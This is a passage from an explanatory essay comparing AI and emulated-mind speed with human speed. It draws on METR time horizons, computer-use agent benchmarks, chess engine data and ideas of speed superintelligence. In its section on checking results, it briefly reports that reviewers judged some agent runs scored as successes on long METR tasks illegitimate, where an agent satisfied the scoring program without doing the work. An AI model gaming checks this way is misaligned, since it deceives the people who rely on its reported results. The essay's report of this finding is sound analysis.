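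The economist Robin Hanson builds much of *The Age of Em* (2016), a study of a society of emulations, on this trade. He expects cost to rise roughly in proportion to speed over a wide range. Suppose an emulation needs 100 machines to run at human speed. Ten hours of thought then take 1,000 machine-hours. At ten times the speed, the emulation needs 1,000 machines but finishes in one hour, so the same thought takes the same number of machine-hours and costs the same. Hanson guesses that typical emulations would run about 1,000 times faster than people. His forecast is about an imagined economy and depends on the software dividing neatly among the machines.

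Delays between machines limit how fast an emulation can run while keeping the brain's relative timing. A spike can take 15 milliseconds to cross the brain, while a signal in an optical cable crosses a hall 100 metres wide in half a microsecond. An emulation spread across the hall could therefore run at up to 30,000 times human speed before cable delay alone made these long-distance signals late. Switches and processors add delays, so the practical limit in a hall of that size would be lower, but a more compact computer could raise it.

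Existing brain simulations fall well short of emulation, because they reproduce general patterns of wiring and activity without copying any individual's memories or skills. But they show how detail and speed trade off. In 2020, Japanese researchers used the K supercomputer to simulate 68 billion very simple neurons, about as many as a human cerebellum contains, and the simulation ran 578 times slower than real time. In 2025, a team from the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions simulated a mouse's whole cortex on K's successor, Fugaku. That model had only about ten million neurons, but each had electrically distinct branches, and it ran about 32 times slower than real time.

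Fugaku is dozens of times more powerful than K, and the mouse model used more than 10,000 times as much computing capacity per neuron. Some of that difference arises because most cells in the cerebellum have very few inputs. Much of the rest comes from the mouse model's extra detail.

Smaller models already run faster than biological brain tissue. In 2023, engineers at RWTH Aachen University ran a standard model of a square millimetre of cortex, with about 77,000 neurons, at 20 times real time on a cluster of reprogrammable chips. At Heidelberg University, the BrainScaleS project builds circuits whose voltages behave like those of neurons but change 1,000 to 10,000 times faster. These systems are tiny compared with a brain, and scaling them up would lengthen the paths between neurons. But they show that brain-like activity doesn't have to run at the brain's pace.

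### Where ability and speed come apart

The engineering limits all depend on things designers can change, such as the number of layers, how fast memory can be read, the distance between chips, or the detail of a simulation. None of them depends on the speed of a neuron, so it would be a coincidence if together they made every human-level system run at human speed.

Today's models may be fast because they are still too small, and full human-level ability may need a vastly larger and slower one. But to support the claim that such a model must think at human speed, the slowdown would have to be very large and end near human speed. If Erdil's square-root rule held, a model with 100 times as many weights would run a tenth as fast on the same type of chip. A model running at 750 tokens per second would drop to 75, about the standard speed of the best models today. With enough additional weights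 it would become slower than a person, but a faster chip would speed it up again.

Chess shows that ability can come before speed. Erdil pointed out in the discussion of his post that around 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, programs on home computers could match the best humans only if given orders of magnitude more time. Deep Blue could play within normal time limits because it ran on a supercomputer. Today a phone can beat the world champion using a fraction of the champion's time.

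## Do today's AI systems finish tasks faster than people?

Erdil used the chess example to answer a commenter who thought that machines skip the slow phase. The commenter wrote that wherever people had "successfully gotten AI to do a task at all", it had done the task "far far faster than humans". Computers that could only do arithmetic already did it much faster than people, and language models write faster than any author. If the commenter is right, the speed claim is false for every skill machines have acquired so far.

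### Slow successes that nobody counts

Erdil called the commenter's claim a tautology. He argued that people say AI can do a task only once it beats the best humans at it while working at a normal pace. For years the best Go programs played like strong amateurs. Erdil thinks it would have been just as fair to say that computers had mastered Go but needed an absurdly long time for each move, though nobody did.

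The home chess programs of 1997 were rated about 2,400 to 2,500 on the Elo scale, which ranks players by their results, while Kasparov was rated about 2,800. Erdil argued that enough extra time would have closed that gap. If so, the programs could already play as well as Kasparov, but only with the extra time.

The commenter replied that extra time helped people more than programs. In correspondence chess, a strong player follows a few promising lines very deeply, while the programs of the time were limited by the exponential growth in possible positions. A home computer with 16 megabytes might also have run out of memory before it could use the extra time. These points may be true, but they apply to a contest in which both sides get longer to think, and Erdil had given more time only to the computer. A grandmaster slowed down tenfold would also do badly with the same time limit as an opponent.

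The commenter had a better point, which was that such examples are easy to produce. With no limit on time or memory, a program that tries every line of play is unbeatable, so computers mastered chess in theory as soon as someone wrote such a program. Finding proofs by exhaustive search has the same problem. The home computers of 1997 are a much better example if they needed a thousand times longer than a grandmaster than if they needed a trillion times longer, and neither side gave a figure.

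Weaker versions of the claim avoid the tautology. Erdil saw some truth in the idea that machines go quickly from being much slower than people to being much faster, because the computation they need to match experts falls steeply. Another participant suggested that whenever a machine-learning system reaches human level at a task, it can work significantly faster than a person. A third looked for a task that machines had once done slowly at human level and still could not do quickly decades later, and concluded that there could hardly be one because chips had sped up so much in the meantime.

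"Far far faster" also covers gaps of very different sizes. Erdil estimates that computers multiply 32-bit numbers at least ten billion times faster than people but write text only about 20 times faster.

A fair test requires choosing the tasks in advance, timing people and AI systems on the same ones, and reporting the failures too. Few studies do all three.

### A time horizon is not a running time

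The most widely quoted figures that combine AI and working time come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced its measure, the 50% time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. If a task takes people time *h*, the model's chance of completing it is roughly

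p(h) = 1 / (1 + (h / H)^b)

where *b* sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. *H* is the time horizon, because at *h* = *H* the chance is exactly one half.

A horizon of eight hours means that the model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person eight hours. The model might need 20 minutes or 20 hours. Many people read the figure as the time an AI can work alone. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, mentions that readers have often misinterpreted the chart.

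METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps, are "typically several times faster than humans on tasks they complete successfully". METR gives no exact times because they vary greatly with the provider and the set-up. Agents are faster mainly because they take fewer actions. They often write a program in one go where a person would build it up piece by piece, and they have less to look up. Many also write code faster.

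That supports the commenter for software, but the selection problem returns because the comparison covers only "tasks they complete successfully" and leaves out an agent that works for three hours and fails. The human times are also slower than they could be, because METR's professionals come to each task without background, like a new hire or a freelance contractor. Someone who already knew the project would finish sooner.

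*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's November 2026 update to its measurements, which added longer and more open-ended tasks. GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates, so a speed comparison at this length would compare an AI's actual time with an estimate of a person's.

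Human time is an imperfect measure even of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human times could raise or lower the time horizons by a factor of 2.3, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

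The speed gap is largest on questions that a model answers without writing out any reasoning. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5.5 had a 50% chance of correctly answering questions that take people about three minutes. A short answer needs only a few tokens. Even if the model took a full second to read the question and reply, it would be about 180 times faster than a person.

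It would also be wrong half the time, so the gain for a user in a hurry would be smaller than that number. But in a follow-up, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 sets of questions, so on those sets it loses almost no accuracy by answering quickly.

### Mouse, keyboard and screen

Computer-use agents operate ordinary software much as a person does, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. They are usually slower than people, often much slower.

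*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,910 small tasks on web pages, such as picking a date or filtering a table of invoices. One person did every task twice, and the faster attempts, which averaged 4.8 seconds, served as the human baseline. The fastest combination of AI model and set-up took 3.7 times as long as the person, and the slowest took 21.5 times as long, or about 72 seconds per successful task. On a harder set of 912 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 65% and averaged 67.4 seconds on those it completed, compared with 7.1 seconds for the person.

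These averages leave out failed runs, which should make the agents look faster, but the agents were still slower than people. Every combination took at least 3.7 times as long as people did, even though the tasks were within the agents' ability. Gemini 3 Flash, in its best set-up, completed 95% of the main set. The commenter's claim is therefore false as stated.

We can split the delay into two parts:

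time ratio = (agent's steps / person's steps) × (agent's time per step / person's time per step)

In two of the set-ups, the agent received a screenshot and either a list of the page's buttons and fields or numbered labels for them. It then typically needed no more steps than the person did, so most of the delay came from the time between steps. The person averaged 2.7 steps per task and 1.8 seconds per step. To match that pace, an agent would have to capture the screen, send the image to the model, wait for a decision and carry it out, all within 1.8 seconds.

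On longer tasks, agents also waste steps. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) studied 16 agents on OSWorld, a widely used set of desktop tasks. The agents could take tens of minutes on tasks that people finish in a few minutes, and even the best used 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. Most of the time went on calls to large models for planning, reflecting on progress and judging the result. Late steps could take three times as long as early ones, probably because the model had a longer history to process.

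*UI-CUBE* (2025) found less waste, with agents using 1.5 to 3.3 times as many steps as people on simple tasks and 1.2 to 2.1 times as many on complex ones. In *OSExpert* (2026), however, agents took about 5 to 50 times as long as human experts on professional workflows. They carried out one action at a time and made a new plan whenever the screen changed. They also kept retrying steps that had already failed, so the exact ratio depends on when the tester stops them.

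Faster chips could close much of this gap without making the models more capable. In *OS-Omni* (2026), people averaged 67.5 steps and 201 seconds per task on five operating systems, or about three seconds per step. To match that time in the same number of steps, an agent running at 50 tokens per second could generate at most 150 tokens per step, even with no time set aside for the screenshot. At 750 tokens per second, it could generate 2,250. But some of the time is spent waiting for software. People needed half as many steps on Android as on macOS but took 25% longer, partly because apps were slow to start and respond.

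The agents that Guan and colleagues timed are no longer the newest, and they ran without the tools that OpenAI and Anthropic supply for operating a computer. Current agents may well do better. An agent can also work without using the screen. To rename 500 files, it can write a short script and finish before a person has renamed ten by hand, though with only a mouse it might take all afternoon.

### When the world does not wait

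In most tests, the environment doesn't change while the model thinks. A web form, for example, looks the same after a minute, so a slow agent can still succeed.

Some tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) include a pop-up window that moves around the screen. People close it easily, but agents that see only occasional screenshots can't do so reliably. Suppose the window stays in one place for two seconds and the agent needs five seconds between looking and clicking. The agent will miss every time unless it can predict where the window will go. More careful reasoning will only add to the delay.

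Specialised programs can keep up with moving targets. Zheng and Meister mention that organisers have had to slow StarCraft programs down to make matches with people fair. A small network that does one job can act many times a second, while a general-purpose agent has to run a very large model before each action.

Live speech puts general models under the same pressure. Even at 750 tokens per second, a voice assistant that wrote 3,000 tokens of reasoning before each reply would leave the caller in awkward silence for four seconds. To avoid this, it has to reason less or keep talking while it reasons.

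An AI system could not finish a half-hour interview in five minutes, however fast it became, because the other person speaks and listens at human speed. Similarly, a driverless car can't reach the station sooner than traffic allows. People and machines therefore take about the same time on tasks like these.

Robots are the clearest case of selection in the debate. The commenter accepted that they are usually much slower than people at humanlike physical tasks, but excluded these tasks because robots are not superhuman at most of them. Yet a robot that took ten minutes to fold a towel neatly would still be able to fold towels. Faster thought would only partly help such a robot, because its motors, the weight of its arms and the safety of people nearby also limit how fast it can move.

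### What decides the ratio

The table sets the measured ratios beside two rough estimates, for short questions and for conversation and driving.

| Kind of task | AI compared with a person | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Short questions answered without written reasoning | Perhaps 100 times faster or more | A few tokens are enough |
| Software tasks that the agent completes | Several times faster | Fewer actions and quicker writing |
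| Conversation and driving | About equal | Other people set the pace |
| Small tasks on a web page | 3.7 to 21.5 times slower | A wait for the model at every step |
| Professional work through a screen | About 5 to 50 times slower | The same wait, plus repeated attempts |

How hard a task is for people does not explain how quickly agents do it. The agents are quick at programming, which takes people years to learn, but clumsy at dragging a slider, which a toddler can do. Guan and colleagues found that agents usually located the right slider, then overshot and undershot the value until they ran out of steps. A person watches the slider and corrects the movement continuously, while the agent moves it, takes a new picture, and thinks again before correcting.

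Whether a language model finishes a task faster than a person depends largely on how often the task forces it to stop and look. Between observations, a model can produce hundreds of lines of code that a person would need hours to type. When it works on a screen, every click may change what comes next, so it has to look again after each one. Looking and pointing take people almost no time or effort, because the brain handles vision and movement in parallel, but writing takes them a long time.

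Models from about the same year therefore range from perhaps a hundred times faster than people to fifty times slower. These figures are not evidence that machines approach human speed as they become more capable.

### From an answer to a checked result

All these comparisons count only the time until the machine finishes its attempt. A user usually also has to wait until somebody has checked the work, and sometimes until the machine has tried again.

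Suppose an attempt takes time *a*, a check takes time *c*, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. If attempts are independent and the checks never err, the average time to an accepted result is

(a + c) / p

A person might do a task in 120 minutes that an agent attempts in 20, with an even chance of success each time. If each attempt takes 15 minutes to check, succeeding takes the agent 70 minutes on average, including checks and retries, which makes it 1.7 times faster than the person rather than six. If each check takes 40 minutes, the average is 120 minutes and the agent is no faster than the person.

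Real attempts are not independent, which can make retrying worse than the formula implies. METR reports that an agent running GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying does not help with a task that the agent always fails. In the example with the 15-minute check, a user who did the work herself after one failed attempt would need 95 minutes on average.

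Checks can also go wrong. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that, on METR tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate. In such cases an agent may satisfy the scoring program without doing the work. Careful checking takes time. The roughly 1,000 runs in a full METR evaluation take about a day in theory, but broken runs, task repairs and human review usually extend the whole process to at least one to two weeks.

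The speed of a draft matters little if nobody accepts the result, and checking is hardest where quality is a matter of judgement. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, though Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar".

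AI models also succeed less often on everyday work than on tidy test tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-based estimates with internal data from OpenAI and Google on how long a task, measured in human working time, models can complete 80% of the time. The internal data put that length at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine at Google, while the METR-based estimates were 33 and 41 times longer. These figures don't measure how fast the models run, but they mean that people have to check longer work more often or divide it into smaller pieces.

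To measure how much time AI saves, researchers also have to time the people who use it. METR (2026) lists what they would need to record, including the time spent writing prompts, waiting, checking output and coding by hand. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a model-training program. Those who used Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that users of the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. These hours included only active human work, not time spent waiting for the model. Both groups used AI, so the result measures the benefit of a newer model over an older one, and the benefit over no AI could be larger.

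According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated in November 2026 that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably caused most of the increase. This is a rate of progress, not the time a task takes, but AI could do single tasks much faster even if the overall gain is modest. If people still did 40% of the work at the old pace and AI did the rest six times faster, the whole job would go only twice as fast.

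## Would a human-level mind that ran faster be more than human-level?

A machine that does a person's job in a tenth of the time is more useful than the person, but it is not obviously more intelligent. Today's AI systems can't show whether speed alone makes a mind more intelligent, because they differ from people in ability as well as speed. A cleaner test case is a mind of exactly human ability, such as an accurate whole brain emulation, that engineers run 10 or 1,000 times faster without changing anything else.

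The philosopher Nick Bostrom would call the faster copy a speed superintelligence but not a quality superintelligence, a distinction he makes in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Speed superintelligence*, a wiki entry by Pablo on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines the first as a mind that can do what a typical human mind can do, "but much faster". *Quality superintelligence*, by Pablo and Leo, defines the second as a mind that is at least as fast as a typical human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent".

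Speed alone could have striking effects. In a passage that Milan (2024) quotes in *On the potential of superfast minds*, Bostrom imagines an emulation running 10,000 times faster than a brain. It would finish a book within seconds, and a doctoral thesis would take it one afternoon. Four hours at that speed would give it about four and a half years of thought without sleep. If a friend dropped a teacup, the emulation would watch it fall for several hours, though for a one-metre fall an hour and a quarter is closer. At a million times human speed, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day.

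Bostrom explains quality superintelligence by comparing people with other animals, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of his chapter. Such a mind could do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, even if it were no better or faster than people at other tasks. He also thinks each kind of superintelligence could eventually produce the other. For example, a fast mind could spend its extra time designing a better one.

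### A thousand years as a dog

The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge made a similar distinction two decades earlier. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he called fast thinking "weak superhumanity" and asked readers to picture a dog whose mind ran very fast: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He clearly expected the answer to be no, unless someone rewired the dog's mind first.

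Nobody can run this experiment, but dogs and wolves have together lived far more than a thousand years without discovering geometry. This is weak evidence, because each puppy starts with little of what earlier dogs learned. A single dog with a thousand years of memories might do better, though it is hard to see how it would reach a proof.

Let *q*(*t*) be the quality of the best answer a mind can give after thinking for time *t*. A copy that runs *k* times faster can give an answer of quality *q*(*kt*) in the same time. Extra speed improves the answer only while *q* is still rising. If a dog stops making progress at geometry after five minutes, running its mind a million times faster won't improve its answers. Rewiring its mind could raise the level at which *q* flattens.

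Vinge thought weak superhumanity could be both dangerous and useful. He imagined a person locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner has a year to think for every 32 seconds the captors experience, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually give them "helpful advice" that led to escape. Extra time could be worth much more to a human mind than to a dog's, because the limit on what a human mind can work out may be much higher.

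### Whether people have a ceiling

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded quantum computing, thinks that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that anyone could explain. His argument, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *David Deutsch*, starts from the computer science result that a universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, if it has enough time and memory. Deutsch says that our brains are universal in this sense, so their hardware can limit us only through speed and memory, and technology could extend both.

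Deutsch rejects the suspicion that an alien or an AI might have special hardware for concepts we can't grasp. He argues that such hardware would be a kind of computer, so another computer could do its work, and we could add that computer to a brain that lacked it. If he is right, an AGI and a person can reach the same explanations, and a faster AGI reaches them sooner.

Deutsch and Vinge both think that a mind needs the right program before speed is of much use. Deutsch thinks that animals run sophisticated inherited programs but do not create explanations, so speeding up a dog would not help it to explain anything. He even guesses that an ape's brain could hold a human mind after intricate changes to its neurons. The two men disagree about whether a mind could be as far above ours as ours is above a dog's.

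Patel objected that people already seem to differ in more than speed and memory. More than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, where people struggle to find the expiry date on a driving licence, and he doubted that they could all invent quantum computing. Deutsch answered that, apart from brain damage, these differences come from software, meaning what people have learned and wanted to learn. Patel then pointed to identical twins raised in different families, whose IQ scores correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that some unnoticed trait might lead both families to treat the twins alike. That is possible, but he could not name the trait, so the twin studies remain a serious difficulty for his claim about software. They don't directly refute universality, since a slow learner might eventually understand what a fast one does.

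Memory is a bigger problem for the argument. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai* points out that a truly universal computer has unlimited memory. No brain has that, so some ideas may be too large for a person to hold in mind, however long she has. Deutsch replies that she can use a notebook or a computer. Another commenter doubts that this would give her understanding, since a child in kindergarten could learn to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic correctly without understanding the results or why anyone would want them.

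If this objection is right, a human-like mind run a thousand times faster might produce many correct results that it could not grasp as a whole. A larger working memory might help it more than any increase in speed.

Deutsch accepts that speed limits what people can do in practice. He mentions the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. As with the exhaustive search for proofs, extra speed helps little here. A mind with just enough time to check every route through 20 cities could handle only 24 if it ran a million times faster.

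Bostrom would call the fast copy superintelligent, and Genewein and colleagues include a tenfold speed-up in their description of superintelligence. Vinge would call the copy weakly superhuman. Deutsch holds that it has the same range as any person, so "human-level" would be the top of the scale and a faster mind could not be above it. None of these views implies that being fast puts the copy below human level.

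### What extra time buys in chess

Chess is good for measuring *q*(*t*) because players use clocks and computers can judge their moves. In blitz chess, each player has five minutes for the whole game, or about 7.5 seconds per move, according to innovations-report's *Chess masters are quick on the trigger*. Players have little time to work out what could follow each move, so they have to rely on recognising patterns.

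Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, compared blitz results with ratings from normal games. Blitz performance accounted for up to 81% of the variation in skill, although players had less than 5% of the usual time. Much of a strong player's advantage must therefore be available within seconds. But van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, found that ratings predicted results less well as time limits got shorter, which suggests that strong players also benefit from slow calculation.

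Rankings can't show how much worse everyone plays in a hurry, because the order would stay the same if all the players lost the same amount of strength. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) gives a more direct estimate from a program trained to imitate human moves. When people were critically short of time, a version of the program without clock data played better than they did, by an average of about 0.15 pawns per move. A version with clock data blundered about as often as people did. When the researchers changed that data to show a comfortable amount of time, on 183,426 positions that people had faced when short of time, the version's blunder rate fell to 9%. The program only imitates people, but its behaviour suggests that haste causes many of their mistakes.

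Records of how long players spend on each move seem to show the opposite. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) examined more than 80,000 moves by professionals and found that faster moves were better. This doesn't mean that thinking made the players worse, because hard positions cause both long pauses and bad moves. As *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) explains, a long pause may mean that a player is considering the move carefully or that she doesn't know what to do.

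All this evidence comes from people with seconds or minutes per move, so we can learn little from it about how a grandmaster would play with a thousand times as long. Chess programs are more informative for that range. The open-source program Stockfish keeps improving with more time, but each doubling helps less than the one before. *Useful data*, a collection of the Stockfish project's measurements, includes a match in which one copy had eight times as long as the other. The copy with more time won 561 games, drew 434 and lost 5, which is a lead of about 218 points on the Elo rating scale, or 73 per doubling.

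A newer experiment compares extra time with a better program. Testers had Stockfish 17 play the older Stockfish 14, and gave Stockfish 14 more and more time. The table shows Stockfish 17's lead in Elo points when it had 10 or 60 seconds per game, plus a little extra for each move.

| Time given to Stockfish 14 | Lead of Stockfish 17 with 10 seconds | Lead of Stockfish 17 with 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
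| The same | 165 | 164 |
| 4 times as much | 42 | 88 |
| 6 times as much | 7 | 63 |
| 8 times as much | −18 | 46 |

In the short games, the older program needed about six times as much thinking time to match the newer one. In the longer games, eight times as much was not enough, and the project estimates that it would have needed about 16 times as much. Speed can therefore make up for a worse method, but the speed advantage required grows as both sides get more time to think. Eight times the thinking time gained the older program 183 points in the short games and only 118 in the longer ones.

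Some of this flattening comes from the game itself, because very strong programs draw most of their games, and a draw hides small differences in quality. In a March 2026 thread on the TalkChess forum, *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, Uri Blass wrote that doubling the speed once added about 70 points and now gives the top programs almost nothing. The results in the table come from openings that favour one side, which makes draws less common. With more balanced openings, the lead at equal time in the longer games was 72 points instead of 164. In an older thread, *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, participants found that the gain per doubling shrinks much less if the calculation leaves out draws.

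*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) gives the example of noughts and crosses, where two players who both play perfectly can differ only in speed, and more thought will not improve either one's play. The more complex game of chess also has a perfect strategy, though no computer can work it out in full. Proving theorems and designing medicines have no such obvious limit, so extra thinking time could keep improving results for much longer there.

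### What extra time buys a language model

More computation also improves the answers of language models, with similarly shrinking returns. OpenAI reported in 2024 that its reasoning model o1 solved 74% of the problems in a mathematics contest for American secondary-school students with one attempt at each. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised this to 83%, or about 1.5 percentage points per doubling of the number of attempts. With 1,000 attempts and a separate program to pick the best, it reached 93%. A copy running 64 times faster could have made 64 attempts in the time the original took for one.

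Retrying a task helps mostly in the first few attempts, and eventually stops helping. In METR's repeated runs of GPT-5, the model always solved a third of the tasks, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so retries could help only with that last third. If it had an even chance of solving a mixed task on each attempt, and a perfect checker recognised every success, it would complete 50% of all the tasks with one attempt, 58% with two and 65% with four, but never more than 67%.

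This calculation may underestimate a fast mind, because a person who fails at a task remembers the attempt and can read a textbook or try an easier version before trying again. Whether more time helps with the tasks that GPT-5 never solved depends on whether the system can learn in this way while it works. Hutter similarly writes that, given unlimited computation, some search and planning programs find the best answer to a well-defined problem, but many methods level off below the best possible result on more realistic problems, which usually require learning.

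### Work that thinking cannot hurry

Even if a mind keeps improving with more thought, it may have to wait for everything else. Suppose thinking takes up a fraction *f* of a project and becomes *k* times faster, while the rest takes as long as before. Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out what a faster part does for a whole system, gives the overall speed-up as

S = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f* / *k*)

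If thinking takes 90% of the project and becomes 1,000 times faster,

S = 1 / (0.1 + 0.0009) ≈ 9.9

A project that took 100 days would take just over 10, nearly all of them spent on the part that didn't speed up. Making the mind a million times faster would save only about two more hours.

| Share of the project that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Upper limit |
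|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

The share of a project spent on thinking can change, however, because better planning can reduce the need for experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, accept that drug trials, laboratory equipment and experiments that must be done in sequence will slow research down. But they argue that AI researchers could replace some experiments with simulations, reuse old data, and put enormous effort into choosing the most informative experiments. In the 100-day project, a fast mind that planned well enough to need only half the experiments would finish in about five days. Another thousandfold increase in speed would save far less time than this planning would.

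A large team can partly substitute for a fast mind. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that multiplying research effort by 100 has about the same effect as making the research 30 times faster, because people working at the same time duplicate each other's work. By their formula, matching a hundredfold speed-up would take about 460 times the effort. They describe the estimate as conservative. Some of the apparent duplication may come from hiring less able researchers, which would not happen with identical AI systems.

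Hutter points out that making an agent faster has the same effect, from its own point of view, as slowing down its surroundings. It can think longer about each observation, but eventually it will have learned all it can from the information it has. If engineers speed up both the mind and the whole simulated world it lives in, the inhabitants notice no change.

### A year inside, a day outside

Gwern Branwen's *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* tests the value of speed with a chamber from the Japanese cartoon *Dragon Ball Z*. Two people enter it and spend a year there while one day passes outside, so they live 365 times faster than everyone else. They can't leave early, send messages or receive supplies.

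Branwen finds surprisingly few uses for the chamber. A researcher whose hard drive fails on the second day may waste the year. She can't email a colleague to ask about a method, and with nobody to criticise her work she may follow a mistake for months. She also ages a year, and someone who used the chamber to earn a dozen PhDs would come out middle-aged, after spending the best years of his life in something like a prison. The chamber would be useful mainly where a head start is worth a lot and the work needs little from outside, as in Branwen's example of a hedge fund that sends in its analysts with a large store of data.

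An emulation running at 365 times human speed avoids most of these drawbacks. It can stay connected to the internet, although a web page that loads in one second would seem to take six minutes. While it waits, it can switch to another task or slow itself down. It doesn't need a year's supply of food, because the power stations and chip factories that support it are outside. It doesn't age either, so it could earn the dozen PhDs without using up its best years.

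Branwen concludes that people who dismiss the advantages of a fast AI may be picturing it trapped in the chamber. The criticism is fair, but some of the drawbacks remain. If its human colleagues took four minutes to answer a question, the emulation would experience a wait of about a day. It could talk to other emulations instead, though copies of the same person would probably share the same blind spots. Even without ageing, a human mind might not stay sane or keep learning for centuries. Vinge expected a mind running a million times faster to burn out within a few weeks of outside time, each of which it would experience as about 19,000 years.

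By the same reasoning, people are the slow part of a partnership with machines. As the tools get faster, the human share of the work takes up nearly all the time. Branwen argues that this would create pressure to replace the person with an AGI, even if specialised programs were better than the AGI at every task they did.

### When faster means more able

Suppose a task takes a person *T* hours of thought and *w* hours of waiting for the world, and the result is useless after *D* hours. A copy of the person that thinks *k* times faster succeeds if

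*T* / *k* + *w* ≤ *D*

Imagine a doctor who could find a treatment for a poisoned patient after 2,000 hours of thought and 48 hours of laboratory tests. The patient has 72 hours to live. The doctor would fail, but a copy that thinks 1,000 times faster would finish in 50 hours and save the patient. Their difference in speed is a difference in ability to anyone who has to choose between them. The extra speed wouldn't change the outcome if the tests took 100 hours, because both would fail, or if the patient could wait a year, because both would succeed.

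Even when work has no deadline, a person has only a lifetime to do it. Nobody now living could finish a proof that needs a thousand years of one person's thought, though a series of mathematicians might if each could pass on what she had learned. A fast emulation has its greatest advantage on work that people can't divide or hand over. Its speed gives it no advantage on problems where it would run out of ideas early, as a dog would.

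With a large enough increase in speed, the practical gap could be enormous. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, achieved with hundreds of geniuses over five years. He thinks it would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs. A person might nevertheless follow each step of its reasoning, given enough time, whereas no dog could follow ours. (The real project also had to build huge factories, which faster thinking alone could not have done in a second.)

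Chalmers suggests separating improvements in speed from improvements in method, then stipulating which count as an increase in "intelligence". For the doctor's copy, "human-level, at 1,000 times human speed" is the more useful description. A hospital can infer from it that the copy may save patients the original can't, but won't help with a problem the original could never solve.

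## Do people leave mental capacity unused?

Speeding up a mind gives it more time to use the abilities it already has. The claim that people leave mental capacity unused implies that they could do more with their brains even at ordinary human speed. Whether they could depends on whether the unused capacity is idle brain tissue, untrained skill or effort they don't make.

### The ten percent myth

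The saying that people use only ten percent of their brains probably began as a remark about skill. In the 1890s the Harvard psychologists William James and Boris Sidis developed a theory of reserve mental energy and tested it in the upbringing of William Sidis, a child prodigy. James later told audiences that people reach only a fraction of their mental potential. The broadcaster Lowell Thomas added the ten percent figure in 1936, when he wrote in the foreword to Dale Carnegie's *How to Win Friends and Influence People* that James used to say the average man develops only ten percent of his latent mental ability.

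The 10% figure may also come partly from early brain research. Discover's *10% Myth, 1% Fact?* traces it to the term "silent cortex", which referred to the large part of the cortex that stays quiet during tasks such as walking and smelling. Those regions become active when people make decisions or recall memories, but the figure persisted.

Damage to almost any area of the brain impairs some ability. If nine-tenths of the brain did nothing, most strokes would be harmless. Scans show activity throughout the brain, even during sleep. The brain also uses about 20% of the body's energy while making up 2% of its weight, and a big head makes childbirth dangerous. Natural selection would hardly have kept an organ with these drawbacks if most of it were useless.

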